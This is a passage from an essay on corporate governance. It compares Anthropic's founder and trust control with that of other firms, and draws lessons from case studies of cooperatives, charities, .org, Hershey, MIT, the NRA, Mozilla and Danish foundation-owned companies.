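Anthropic's structure spreads power more widely than Meta's or that of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to Reuters. Zuckerberg and Musk can each win a shareholder vote alone, and neither company has a body like the LTBT to choose most of the directors.

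When one person controls a company, it can be expensive for everyone else. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could make their case, but they could not win while Zuckerberg opposed them.

At Anthropic, one founder who wanted to ignore such a warning would have to persuade three others, and would still face a board that the founders mostly did not choose. This is an advantage only if the founders sometimes disagree. Two of them are siblings, all seven worked together at OpenAI, and Reuters reports that they have stayed united since founding the company. If they always vote together, they have the same effect as a single voter, like the friendly shareholders in the Banzhaf example.

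### A dispute that has not happened

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and in June it released a related model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the delay was easier because the trust and the founders agreed, and because the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. The episode is evidence that Anthropic can put off a profitable release, but it gives little evidence of what the trust could do alone.

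No trust has overruled the founders of an AI company in a public dispute. OpenAI's nonprofit board came closest in 2023, but it gave way within five days. During the weekend of that dispute, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it couldn't. Anthropic's trust did not have a majority of the board then. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar dispute could happen there.

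If the trustees now wanted to hold back a model that all seven founders wanted to release, they would have to learn of the plan in time, fill the empty board seat and make sure all four of their directors would vote for a delay. The founders could then ask shareholders to help them end the trust. Employees might decide that vote. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each, so a delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee more than $4 million.

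## When has member control protected cooperatives, and when has it failed?

Anthropic's founders own 8% or 9% of the company but cast most of the general votes. Cooperatives try to prevent this by giving each member one vote, however much money the member has put in. They have worked this way since the 1840s, so there is much more evidence about how well their rules work than about any rules an AI company has designed.

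### What an outsider can still buy

Under the International Cooperative Alliance's fourth principle, a cooperative may raise capital from outsiders or sign agreements with them, including governments, but only "on terms that ensure democratic control by their members" (quoted in Cooperative Grocer's *Principle Four*).

Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 members who have each paid $100, and an investor puts in another $9 million. In a company with one vote per share, she would have 90% of the votes. In the cooperative, she has one vote out of 10,001, or none if her shares are non-voting. Buying out other members wouldn't give her more votes, because each vote belongs to a person, not a share. If 5,000 members sold her their shares and left, their votes would disappear and she would still have one, out of 5,001.

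An outsider who wants control of a cooperative has to influence its members or its elections. He can offer the members money to turn the cooperative into a company (demutualisation). He can recruit new members who will vote as he asks. Or, if he is already on the board, he can control who gets nominated, so that the vote hardly matters.

Recruiting works best when few members vote, because a bloc needs only a majority of the votes cast. In a cooperative with a million members and 4% turnout, 20,001 people can win, just over 2% of the membership. Turnout that low is realistic. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance.

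An organiser who brings in outsiders may need more people than this, because the existing voters still vote. If all 40,000 oppose him, he needs 40,001 recruits, which would cost about £200,000 at £5 per membership. But if the existing voters are split 22,000 to 18,000 against him, he can reverse the result with 4,001 recruits, for about £20,000.

A cooperative can make it harder for people to join just to swing a vote by requiring new members to wait a year before they vote. It can also set a quorum, a minimum turnout for a valid decision, but a quorum can help a minority block change. Suppose the quorum is 10%, and 7% of members support a reform while 4% oppose it. If both groups vote, turnout is 11% and the reform passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is only 7% and the reform fails.

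### Do all organisations end up under the rule of a few?

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that low participation was unavoidable. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied the German Social Democratic Party, a hard test for his theory because the party believed in equality. He argued that thousands of people can't run an organisation by meeting, so they delegate the work to officials. The officials become experts and control the party's newspapers, money and agenda, while most members are busy or grateful and leave them in charge. An official who might have to go back to a factory job also has a strong reason to hold on to his post. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

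Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, had two lasting internal parties, and sitting officers regularly lost elections. The sociologists gave several reasons. Printers often worked at night and socialised with each other, so they could discuss union politics without going through the officials. The larger local branches were used to running their own affairs. Printing was also well paid, so an officer who lost could return to his old trade without much hardship.

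The printers' union is an exception to Michels's law, but Lipset and his colleagues thought that few unions had the same advantages. Their explanation suggests that a cooperative needs more than equal votes. It also needs an opposition that can reach the members without the board's help. A cooperative whose members rarely meet, and whose board keeps the only mailing list, is closer to the party Michels described.

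### The building societies that paid their members to convert

A British building society is a savings bank and mortgage lender owned by its savers and borrowers. The societies had built up large reserves over generations, and members who closed their accounts had no claim on this money. A 1986 law let societies convert into companies, and the members at the time of conversion could share the value of the reserves.

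Suppose a society has 2 million members and would be worth £3 billion on the stock market. If it converts and divides the shares equally, each member gets £1,500, including someone who opened an account with £100 the year before. Former members who helped build the reserves get nothing. People opened accounts all over the country hoping for such windfalls, and the newspapers called them carpetbaggers.

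Abbey National converted first, in 1989, and gave each member 100 free shares, worth £130 at the offer price. When Halifax converted in 1997, more than 7 million people received shares worth about £2,000 or more on average. By the end of 2000, ten societies had converted or sold themselves to banks. A conversion needed the support of three quarters of the savers who voted, but this requirement gave little protection when most of them expected a payout.

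None of the ten survives as an independent bank. Barclays bought Woolwich, and the Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National and Alliance & Leicester. Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, and Lloyds took over the combined bank during the 2008 financial crisis. The government nationalised Northern Rock and most of Bradford & Bingley that year.

Converting from a building society to a bank contributed to Northern Rock's failure. A building society must raise at least half its funds from members' savings, but as a bank Northern Rock could borrow most of its money on the financial markets, which stopped lending to it in 2007. Dunfermline Building Society remained owned by its members but still failed in 2009, after making bad commercial property loans.

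Since November 1997, Nationwide, the largest society that stayed mutual, has required new members to assign to charity any windfall they would get from a future conversion. In the example above, a new member's £1,500 would go to the charity, so he would earn nothing by opening an account to vote for conversion.

This rule doesn't fully explain why Nationwide stayed mutual. In 1998 its members rejected conversion by only about 34,000 votes, even though most of them had joined before the rule and would still have been paid. The rule matters more over time, because members who can still profit from conversion make up a shrinking share of the membership.

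An asset lock goes further than charitable assignment, because it stops the members from sharing out the assets. The cooperative principles encourage a partial lock, which covers at least some of the reserves. Neither safeguard gives members much say over the managers. In 2024 Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion without holding a member vote, and the law did not require one.

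### Pedernales: elections without opponents

Pedernales Electric Cooperative supplies power to a large area west of Austin, Texas, and had more than 200,000 members in 2007. Every customer was a member with one vote, but a committee appointed by the board usually nominated only one candidate for each seat. Members who didn't attend the annual meeting could return a proxy form that let the board's side vote on their behalf. Directors could therefore stay for decades and choose their own successors, as a charity's trustees often do, even though Pedernales was supposed to belong to its customers.

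Some members sued in 2007, accusing the directors of keeping themselves in power and failing to return the members' share of past surpluses. In a settlement the next year, the cooperative agreed to pay members $23 million over five years. General manager Bennie Fuelberg and the board's president left.

Prosecutors then charged Fuelberg and the cooperative's outside lawyer, Walter Demond, over payments that Demond's law firm had passed to Fuelberg's brother and a director's son. The cooperative had paid for these through the firm's legal bills, so an ordinary review of its accounts would have shown only legal fees. Juries convicted Fuelberg in 2010 and Demond in 2011 of offences that included misapplying the cooperative's money.

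The main safeguard that failed at Pedernales was the contested election. The cooperative dropped its old nomination system in 2008, and dozens of candidates ran for five seats that year. It also let members vote by post or online, and opened board meetings and many of its records to them. Each member had one vote both before and after the scandal, so the difference was whether anyone could stand against the board. Members could not vote out directors who had no opponents, so it took a lawsuit, newspaper reports and pressure from state legislators to bring about the reforms.

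### The Co-operative Group: elected directors who could not supervise a bank

The UK's Co-operative Group, which runs food shops and funeral homes, had about 8 million members and owned a bank. In 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of the capital it needed. The Group lost £2.5 billion that year, the worst result in its history.

Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the bank's failure in April 2014. He put much of the blame on its 2009 merger with Britannia Building Society, which brought in bad property loans, and on directors who did not challenge the managers effectively. Britannia had also been a mutual, so outside shareholders had not pushed either side into the deal.

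Lord Myners, a former City minister, published his review of the whole Group's governance a week after Kelly's. Ordinary members elected area committees, which chose regional boards, and the regional boards filled most of the seats on the Group's board. Candidates advanced by winning over other committee members, and nobody had to check whether they understood banking. Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, rose through this system and chaired the bank from 2010 to 2013. Myners concluded that the elected directors lacked the skills to oversee such a large business.

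The Group had a democratic structure, but its members were three steps away from the board, and the people they elected could not judge what managers told them. Members' representatives approved most of Myners's reforms in 2014. Directors with business experience now hold most of the board seats, while members elect a council of 100 people and vote directly at the annual meeting. Some cooperators feared that this would make the Group too much like an ordinary company. But under the old board, the Group had already had to let the bank's bondholders, including American hedge funds, take 70% of the bank to cover its capital shortfall. The fourth principle had little force by then, because a cooperative that urgently needs money cannot insist on terms that keep its members in control.

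The Co-operative Group sold its last shares in the Co-operative Bank in 2017. The bank returned to mutual ownership in January 2025, when Coventry Building Society bought it for £780 million.

### Mountain Equipment Co-op: a sale without a vote

Mountain Equipment Co-op (MEC), a Canadian outdoor retailer, had more than 5 million members, who had each paid C$5 for a lifetime share. By 2020 it was losing money, the pandemic had closed its shops for weeks, and it owed its banks about C$74 million. On 14 September the board announced that it had sought creditor protection and agreed to sell the business to Kingswood Capital Management, a Los Angeles investment firm.

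Members normally had to approve a sale of the whole business. But under Canadian insolvency law a court can authorise a sale without the owners' approval. Members collected more than 100,000 signatures against the deal and asked the court for time to look for an alternative. The judge approved the sale in early October, after Kingswood promised to keep at least 17 of the 22 shops and three quarters of the staff.

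The judge's decision is understandable, because delay could have led to job losses and the lenders were unlikely to wait for 5 million people to vote. The members would have had to act years earlier, while MEC could still pay its debts, but most had joined to buy a tent or a jacket, and few voted in its board elections. An asset lock might not have saved MEC either, because creditors have to be paid before anyone can decide what to do with the remaining assets.

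Bank debt can undermine one member, one vote even when no member is corrupt and nobody plans a takeover. A lender has no vote while the cooperative is healthy, but it can decide the cooperative's future if the cooperative can't repay its loans. An AI cooperative that borrowed to buy chips would run the same risk.

### READ-COOP: a working AI cooperative

READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, which uses AI to turn images of old handwriting into searchable text. The cooperative trains and hosts its own models. After a year-long search, Terras and colleagues found no other cooperative that openly developed and hosted its own AI platform for other people to use.

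Transkribus grew out of two research projects funded with €10.6 million from the EU and its partners. When the money ran out in 2019, the universities behind it needed a way to keep it going. According to the University of Innsbruck's *Transkribus becomes European Cooperative Society*, project leader Günter Mühlberger said that a European cooperative could do business and still let new members become co-owners. The cooperative had 55 members at its first annual meeting and now has more than 250, mostly universities, libraries, archives and individual researchers.

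READ-COOP only partly follows one member, one vote. Under the *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022), each share costs €250 and an individual has one vote. An institution must buy at least four shares and gets one vote for every four, up to five votes. A library that spends €500,000 therefore has the same five votes as one that spends €5,000. EU law allows this limited weighting. Investing members, who support the cooperative but can't use its services, may together hold no more than 25% of the votes. If the users have 300 votes, the investors can have at most 100.

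In October 2024, individuals made up 45% of READ-COOP's members but owned only 10% of its shares. If each of these roughly 100 people held one share, the cooperative's total share capital was about €250,000. That is enough to test voting rules but not to train a large general-purpose model. Most of the cooperative's income comes from selling its services.

According to figures from Terras and colleagues, attendance at the annual meetings has been far higher than in most cooperatives, but it has fallen as membership has grown.

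| Year | Members | Members present or represented | Share of votes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 147 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 29% | 41% |

At 2025 turnout, a bloc would need a little over 20% of all votes to win, ten times the share it would need in a cooperative with 4% turnout. Most of the paper's nine authors declare that they sit on the board of READ-COOP, and one of the two peer reviewers did not approve the paper. The attendance figures are easier to trust than the paper's more general claims about member satisfaction, which rest on a survey that only 34 people answered. About 70% of them had attended an annual meeting, so they were unusually committed members.

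Some of the rules would have prevented what happened at Pedernales. Any member can nominate a candidate up to five days before the meeting. Nobody can act as proxy for more than one member, so the board can't collect hundreds of votes from absent members. The chair of the board can't also run the business, and members with a tenth of the votes can call a special meeting.

Recruiting voters would still be fairly cheap. Suppose members cast 200 of their 500 votes at a meeting. An organiser could outvote them by signing up 201 individuals at €312.50 each, including the first year's fee, for a total of about €63,000. Most of that would be refundable when the recruits left. Changing the statutes requires a three-quarters majority, which would take 600 recruits and about €188,000. The main obstacle to taking over READ-COOP this way is that the board must approve every new member. A board that wanted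 to stay in power could also use this rule to keep critics out, although anyone it rejects can appeal to the members.

The quorum for major changes is also weak, because it applies only to the first meeting. Members with half the votes must be present to amend the statutes or dissolve the cooperative, but if too few come, the board calls a second meeting that can decide however many attend. If members with 4% of the votes attended the second meeting, those with 3% would be enough to change the statutes.

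READ-COOP's asset lock also has a gap. The cooperative keeps its surplus in the business, and members who leave get back no more than they paid for their shares. But if it dissolves, its members can vote to share what is left among themselves. The EU regulation on European cooperatives favours giving such assets to another cooperative or a cause of general interest, though national law can allow other arrangements. If READ-COOP had €5 million left after paying its debts and 255 members split it equally, each would get almost €20,000, including individuals who had paid €250. The building societies' members faced the same temptation. There is no sign that anyone at READ-COOP wants to do this, but the cooperative could remove the temptation now by adopting a rule like Nationwide's.

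The cooperative seems stable but is under some pressure. It reduced its staff slightly in early 2024, which cut personnel costs from 85% of turnover to 70%. In May 2025 Mühlberger stepped down as chair and Andy Stauder left as managing director. An April 2026 copy of Transkribus' *Press and media* page lists more than 20 employees and an elected board of five.

READ-COOP's experience shows that a cooperative can own and improve a specialised AI system, at least if public grants pay for the early research. Its members also want much the same thing, which makes it easier for them to agree. READ-COOP's experience doesn't show that a cooperative could finance a laboratory as expensive as Anthropic, or that members would keep attending meetings in a cooperative of millions.

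Member control also differs from control by everyone the system affects. Transkribus had 235,000 registered users in October 2024 but only 227 members, or about one member for every thousand users. Some of those members are large institutions with many users, but most users have no vote. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Full List of the Matters highlighted ‘for future consideration’* (2026) recommends that a cooperative examine its reasons if it trades more with outsiders than with its members. A general-purpose chatbot would have the same problem on a far larger scale, because it can affect people who have never used it.

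General-purpose models may also make READ-COOP more dependent on other companies. Systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini are getting better at reading old handwriting. In interviews for *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026), the cooperative's two executive directors said they would connect existing large models to Transkribus instead of building their own. Users will have to opt in before an outside model receives their documents. READ-COOP's members can vote on whether to offer such a model, but not on its price or on how its maker changes it.

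## When have charities and foundations resisted buyers and donors?

READ-COOP's members could vote to share out its assets, but a charity has no members or owners who may do that. A charity therefore cannot legally make the kind of payment that persuaded building society members to vote for conversion. If a charity sells a business, it must still use the money for its charitable purpose.

Trustees and directors must also act for the charity's purpose and not for themselves. Donors can restrict how a gift is used. A university that receives $10 million for cancer research can't spend it on a new headquarters, and it normally needs a court's permission to change the gift's purpose.

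Enforcement is the weak point because trustees often pick their own successors, which leaves it mostly to the state attorney general. Most attorneys general are elected politicians who gain little from supervising charities, as Klick and Sitkoff (2008) point out in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. According to the Capital Research Center, when former pupils of the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania challenged its trustees, the court ruled that they had no right to sue because the founder had not intended graduates to act as a "shadow board". Almost half of American states let donors sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the founders of many large charities died long ago.

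The rules also protect a charity's money better than the service it provides. A charity that sells a hospital for a fair price and spends the proceeds well may break no rule, even if the patients end up with a worse hospital. The same problem arose when a nonprofit tried to sell the .org internet registry.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit, runs .org, the ending of more than 10 million web addresses, many of which belong to charities. Another nonprofit, the Internet Society, owns PIR and receives much of its income. PIR operates .org under a contract with ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system.

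In 2019 ICANN removed a rule that had limited .org price rises to 10% a year. Becerra (2020), California's attorney general at the time, wrote in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* that more than 3,000 public comments had opposed the change and only six people had supported it. A few months later, on 13 November, the Internet Society announced it had agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. ICANN's former chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was part of the buyout (Domain Name Wire, 2026).

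The charities that used .org learned of the planned sale only after the two sides had agreed on it. They learned the price, $1.135 billion, at a webinar more than two weeks later (Domain Name Wire, 2019). The Internet Society's chief executive defended this in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On* (Sullivan, 2020). He wrote that a long consultation would have left PIR's staff and customers uncertain, and that the trustees had voted for the sale unanimously because they thought everyone would benefit. The trustees owed their duty to the Internet Society, which would have received a large endowment, and not to the users of .org, so they could approve the sale in good faith even if it left those users worse off.

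The users had no vote, but PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to any change of control. ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent. PIR also needed approval in Pennsylvania, where it was registered, to become a for-profit company. California's attorney general had no direct authority over the seller, but he supervised ICANN.

Opponents used the time this gave them to campaign, and by the end 871 organisations and more than 27,000 people had signed a letter against the sale, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. ICANN asked PIR for more information three times, and the two agreed to extend the deadline five times. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) records that PIR still would not say exactly how much of the company each investor would own.

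Ethos offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to the rules on censorship and users' data. ICANN doubted that the council would be independent, because PIR's board would have had to approve its members. On 15 April 2020 Becerra urged ICANN to reject the sale and threatened to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. ICANN rejected it on 30 April, objecting to the hidden investors, the loss of PIR's nonprofit status and a $360 million loan that PIR would have had to repay, although the loan was for the benefit of the buyer and seller.

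ICANN said Becerra's letter was only one of its reasons for refusing, but in Domain Name Wire's view the sale looked likely to go ahead until he stepped in. ICANN already had the contractual right to refuse, and the threat from its supervisor gave it a strong reason to do so.

The refusal doesn't seem to have cost the Internet Society much. Domain Name Wire had estimated that an endowment from the sale would earn the society at least $50 million a year. According to Public Interest Registry's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026), the registry gave the society and its foundation $61 million in 2025, and the society still owns the registry. But the society remains dependent on one source of income, whereas an endowment would have been spread across many investments.

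Users of .org probably saved a lot of money. PIR kept its wholesale price at $9.93 a year until June 2026, when it rose to $11. If Ethos had raised the price by 10% a year, it would have reached nearly $20. By comparison, a for-profit company runs .info, which lost its price cap at the same time. Murphy, who writes about the domain name industry, reports that the company raised its price from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025. If each of .org's 11 million addresses had cost $8 more in 2025, their owners would have paid an extra $88 million.

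Sullivan objected that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be, and had given in to political pressure. He has a point, because ICANN had routinely approved other changes of control. The public's protection depended on a clause in a contract between two nonprofits and on one of them being based in California. The Internet Society has since said that PIR is not for sale, but that promise is not an asset lock.

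### The sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey, who founded the American chocolate company, put its shares into a trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children. The trust owns roughly 30% of the company but holds over 75% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. When Klick and Sitkoff wrote, these shares made up more than half of the trust's wealth, so the school's future depended heavily on the price of one stock.

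In 2002 the trustees decided to sell their controlling stake in Hershey and spread the money across other investments. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had urged them to diversify, though not necessarily by selling the company. The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on 25 July, and Hershey's shares rose that day from $62.50 to $78.30. The company's chief executive opposed the sale, and residents of the town of Hershey organised rallies because they feared a buyer would close the factory.

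Fisher, who was running for governor, now opposed the sale as well. He had no veto, so on 12 August he asked the local court that supervised the trust to make any sale subject to its approval. Eleven days later he asked the court to halt the sale in the meantime. At a hearing on 3 September, a former chief executive of Hershey testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and start with the oldest plant. The judge halted the sale the next day. Legal experts told reporters that an appeal court would probably overturn the order, but the trustees abandoned the sale later that month and turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley. Hershey's share price fell to $65.

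Klick and Sitkoff compared these price movements with the rest of the market and estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of that, which was 15% of its value and equivalent to $67,000 for every resident of the town. They concluded that Fisher protected local voters at the expense of the children the trust was supposed to help.

Their estimate comes from a single company, as they acknowledge. The rise in the share price reflects what investors expected a buyer to pay, and does not show that a buyer would have run Hershey better. The trust also did not do badly by waiting, since in 2016 the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, which Hershey's board refused. But a diversified portfolio might have grown as much with less risk.

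The disagreement is partly about whom a charity serves. Fisher told the court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* says this argument reversed basic principles of trust law. If Fisher was right, an attorney general may weigh local jobs against the needs of pupils. Pennsylvania later passed a law requiring trustees to consider the effect on the community in such cases. An official who can stop a sale may therefore use that power to benefit his own voters. California's attorney general similarly obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

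### Epstein's gifts to MIT

The financier Jeffrey Epstein gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $850,000 in ten donations between 2002 and 2017. The first, of $100,000, supported the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The other nine came after Epstein's 2008 conviction for a sex offence involving a minor, according to The Tech's *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT’s administration approved Epstein’s donations* (2020). Of the $750,000 they provided, $525,000 went to the MIT Media Lab, which Joi Ito directed, and $225,000 to Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering.

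Three senior administrators, Jeffrey Newton, Gregory Morgan and Israel Ruiz, knew about Epstein's conviction and allowed his later gifts to MIT. They required that the gifts stay anonymous and that Epstein not publicise them, according to MIT Technology Review. These conditions were meant to stop him from using MIT to repair his reputation, but they also prevented students and staff from objecting and made it hard for anyone to check whether he was getting something in return. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so the administrators had not broken one, as WBUR's *3 MIT Leaders Who Approved Jeffrey Epstein Donations Did 'Serious Damage'* (2020) reports.

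Press reports exposed the arrangement in September 2019, and Ito resigned. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter, whose lawyers interviewed 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and documents. They found in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) that MIT's president had not approved the gifts, and that Epstein had used two $50,000 donations to Lloyd in 2012 to test whether MIT would take his money.

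They also concluded that Lloyd had "purposefully failed" to tell administrators about the source of the 2012 gifts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020). A later faculty panel disagreed in part, finding that Lloyd had not tried to hide the donor's name, but MIT still disciplined him for not passing on what he knew about Epstein.

Epstein may have influenced the Media Lab's funding beyond his own gifts. He claimed credit for millions of dollars that the laboratory received from Bill Gates and the investor Leon Black, though the lawyers found nothing wrong with those donations. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) reports that Ito had suggested getting round the problem of Epstein's name by swapping donations with someone else's foundation. If Epstein gave $1 million to another charity, and that charity's usual donor gave $1 million to the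 Media Lab, the laboratory's records would show only the second donor. Epstein would be the hidden source of the gift, much like the hidden beneficial owner of a shareholding.

The 2020 review relied largely on what MIT and its staff could provide. Emails from Epstein's estate later showed how much such a review can miss about a donor's wider relationships. The emails, which a US House committee published in November 2025, included years of friendly correspondence with Larry Summers, a former Harvard president who had joined OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis. Summers resigned from the board within days of their publication.

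The Media Lab had an annual budget of tens of millions of dollars, so it did not depend on Epstein's gifts and could have refused them at little cost. However, nobody with a reason to refuse the gifts was told about them.

### The National Rifle Association

At the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun owners' group, the money went to the people in charge. In 2020 the attorney general of New York, Letitia James, sued the NRA and several of its leaders, alleging that they had spent its charitable funds on themselves. Among other things, she accused Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA for more than 30 years, of using its money for private flights and holidays.

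As at Pedernales, a supplier's bills hid some of the spending. The NRA's advertising agency paid for LaPierre's expensive suits and then billed the NRA. Members elected the board, but a board with 76 seats can't easily question a chief executive. In January 2021 LaPierre put the NRA into bankruptcy in Texas without telling most of the directors. A federal judge dismissed the case that May because the NRA had not filed it in good faith, according to Norwood News.

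In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had caused the NRA $5.4 million in damages and that its former finance chief, Wilson Phillips, had caused another $2 million. LaPierre had already repaid about $1 million, so together they owed $6.35 million plus 9% interest (Shooting News Weekly, *Final Judgment Brings New York AG’s Suit Against the NRA*). Judge Joel Cohen also banned LaPierre from holding a paid position at the NRA for ten years.

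The final judgment in the NRA case, in December 2024, focused on the audit committee, which should have stopped the spending. No one who served on it between 2014 and 2022 may return, and the full board must choose the committee's future members, according to Newsday. The NRA must also tell its members each year how much its leaders spend on first-class travel, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns. ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant* reports that the court must approve any deal to settle LaPierre's debt, which prevents a friendly board from quietly forgiving it.

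Cohen refused James's requests to dissolve the NRA and appoint an independent monitor, and he rejected seven of her proposed reforms (Insurance Journal, 2024). The NRA's law firm, Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors, called the outcome a historic victory (*Brewer Firm Congratulates NRA on Historic Victory in NYAG Litigation*, 2024) and argued that James, a Democrat, wanted to eliminate the association. She had called the NRA a terrorist organisation during her election campaign, so its members had some reason to doubt her motives, but a jury accepted much of the evidence.

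An attorney general's power to sue is valuable, but at the NRA the remedy came years after the spending. The $6.35 million also doesn't include the NRA's legal fees, which were paid partly with money from the members the lawsuit was meant to protect.

### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, depends heavily on money from Google, though nobody at Mozilla has stolen or hidden anything. A nonprofit foundation owns the company that develops Firefox. Google pays that company to make Google the browser's default search engine, and also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor.

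In 2023 Mozilla received about $495 million of its $653 million in revenue from royalties, mostly from Google. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's competition case against Google in May 2025. He said that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that Google provided about 85% of that, or roughly 77% of the total. He warned that losing the payments could start a "downward spiral" that put Firefox out of business.

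Mozilla argues that Google's money helps pay for a competitor to Google. Firefox runs on its own engine, the software that turns code into a web page, whereas most other browsers use Google's. Mozilla argued that a court ban on the payments would hurt a small rival more than it would hurt Google. Mozilla has also made decisions that Google probably did not want. In 2014 it made Yahoo its default search engine in the United States, and since 2019 Firefox has by default blocked many of the advertising trackers that follow people between websites.

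The Yahoo deal also shows how hard it is for Mozilla to leave Google. Mozilla ended the deal in 2017 and went back to Google, and its leaders later testified that users had disliked the change. In the competition case, Mozilla argued against a ban that Google also opposed. Mozilla had an honest reason for its position and may have been right, but it could hardly have afforded to take the other side. Mozilla fits Lessig's idea of dependence corruption better than most examples because it has promised to serve the public but relies on a company whose interests often differ from the public's. It is harder to establish whether this dependence has changed what Mozilla builds.

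In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep paying for default positions but banned exclusive contracts. He later limited default deals to one year. This gives rival search engines more chances to bid, but Mozilla now has to renegotiate the deal that provides most of its income every year. Mozilla's best protection is its reserves, which it put at about $1.4 billion in early 2026. They would cover about two years of revenue at the 2023 level, which would give Mozilla time to look for other customers but could not permanently replace Google's payments.

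### Companies that foundations own

Denmark offers a larger and less troubled sample than the cases so far, because foundations control many of its biggest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The founder usually gave the foundation shares with extra votes and wrote in its deed that it should keep control. No investor can then buy the company unless the foundation agrees, and a public authority supervises the foundation. American tax law has discouraged private foundations from owning large stakes in businesses since 1969, so the United States has few similar companies to study.

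Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In a 2004 paper, he and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than others. This is surprising because a foundation has no owners who would gain from pushing managers to do better.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their executives less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies last at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

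That difference probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders normally hand over a company that has already succeeded, so the weakest companies fail before a foundation could own them. Suppose 100 companies start up and 70 fail within ten years. If ten of the 30 survivors then pass to foundations, those ten will look unusually durable even if the new owner changes nothing. If researchers also count a company as dead once a competitor buys it, a foundation that never sells will improve the survival rate without making the business any healthier. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't assign founders at random to give their companies away.

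Another study is more useful for designing a foundation because it compares foundation-owned companies with each other. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen examined 113 such companies in Denmark. Companies performed better when they were more distant from their foundation, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes a foundation's directors judge the company as an outside owner would. This finding is also a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than a public mission, but it counts against OpenAI's view that overlapping boards are an advantage.

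Danish foundations can also use their power forcefully. Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and in October 2025 the foundation that controls it wanted to change the company's board faster than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of both boards. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the foundation got its way, perhaps because no rival was ready to take on the whole business, including its staff and suppliers. But sharing a chair removed some of the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful.

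### Why sales are easier to stop than spending

The proposed .org and Hershey sales were single, large transactions that would have taken months to complete. Opponents heard about them in time, and somebody outside the charity had the power to delay them. The MIT gifts and the NRA's spending involved many smaller payments that insiders could approve by themselves. By the time outsiders could act, insiders had already accepted the gifts or spent the money. Mozilla's dependence on Google grew through contracts that nobody had a legal reason to stop.

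How a charity chooses its board explains less than one might expect about whether it resists buyers and donors. Trustees who picked their own successors ran the Hershey trust, and similar boards run many successful Danish foundations, whereas the NRA's members elected its board. In each of the blocked sales, someone who gained nothing from the deal had a right to object that took effect before it closed, and was willing to use that right.

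Two blocked sales and two scandals are very little evidence for this reading. All four are known because they reached the news or the courts, so the sample omits charities that quietly refused a bad donor and charities whose leaders were never caught. It is also hard to tell whether the right to object or the publicity did more to stop the .org sale. If Klick and Sitkoff's estimate is right, the official who stopped the Hershey sale left the charity poorer, and that case should count as a failure.

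## Who pays the evaluators, researchers and politicians who check AI companies?

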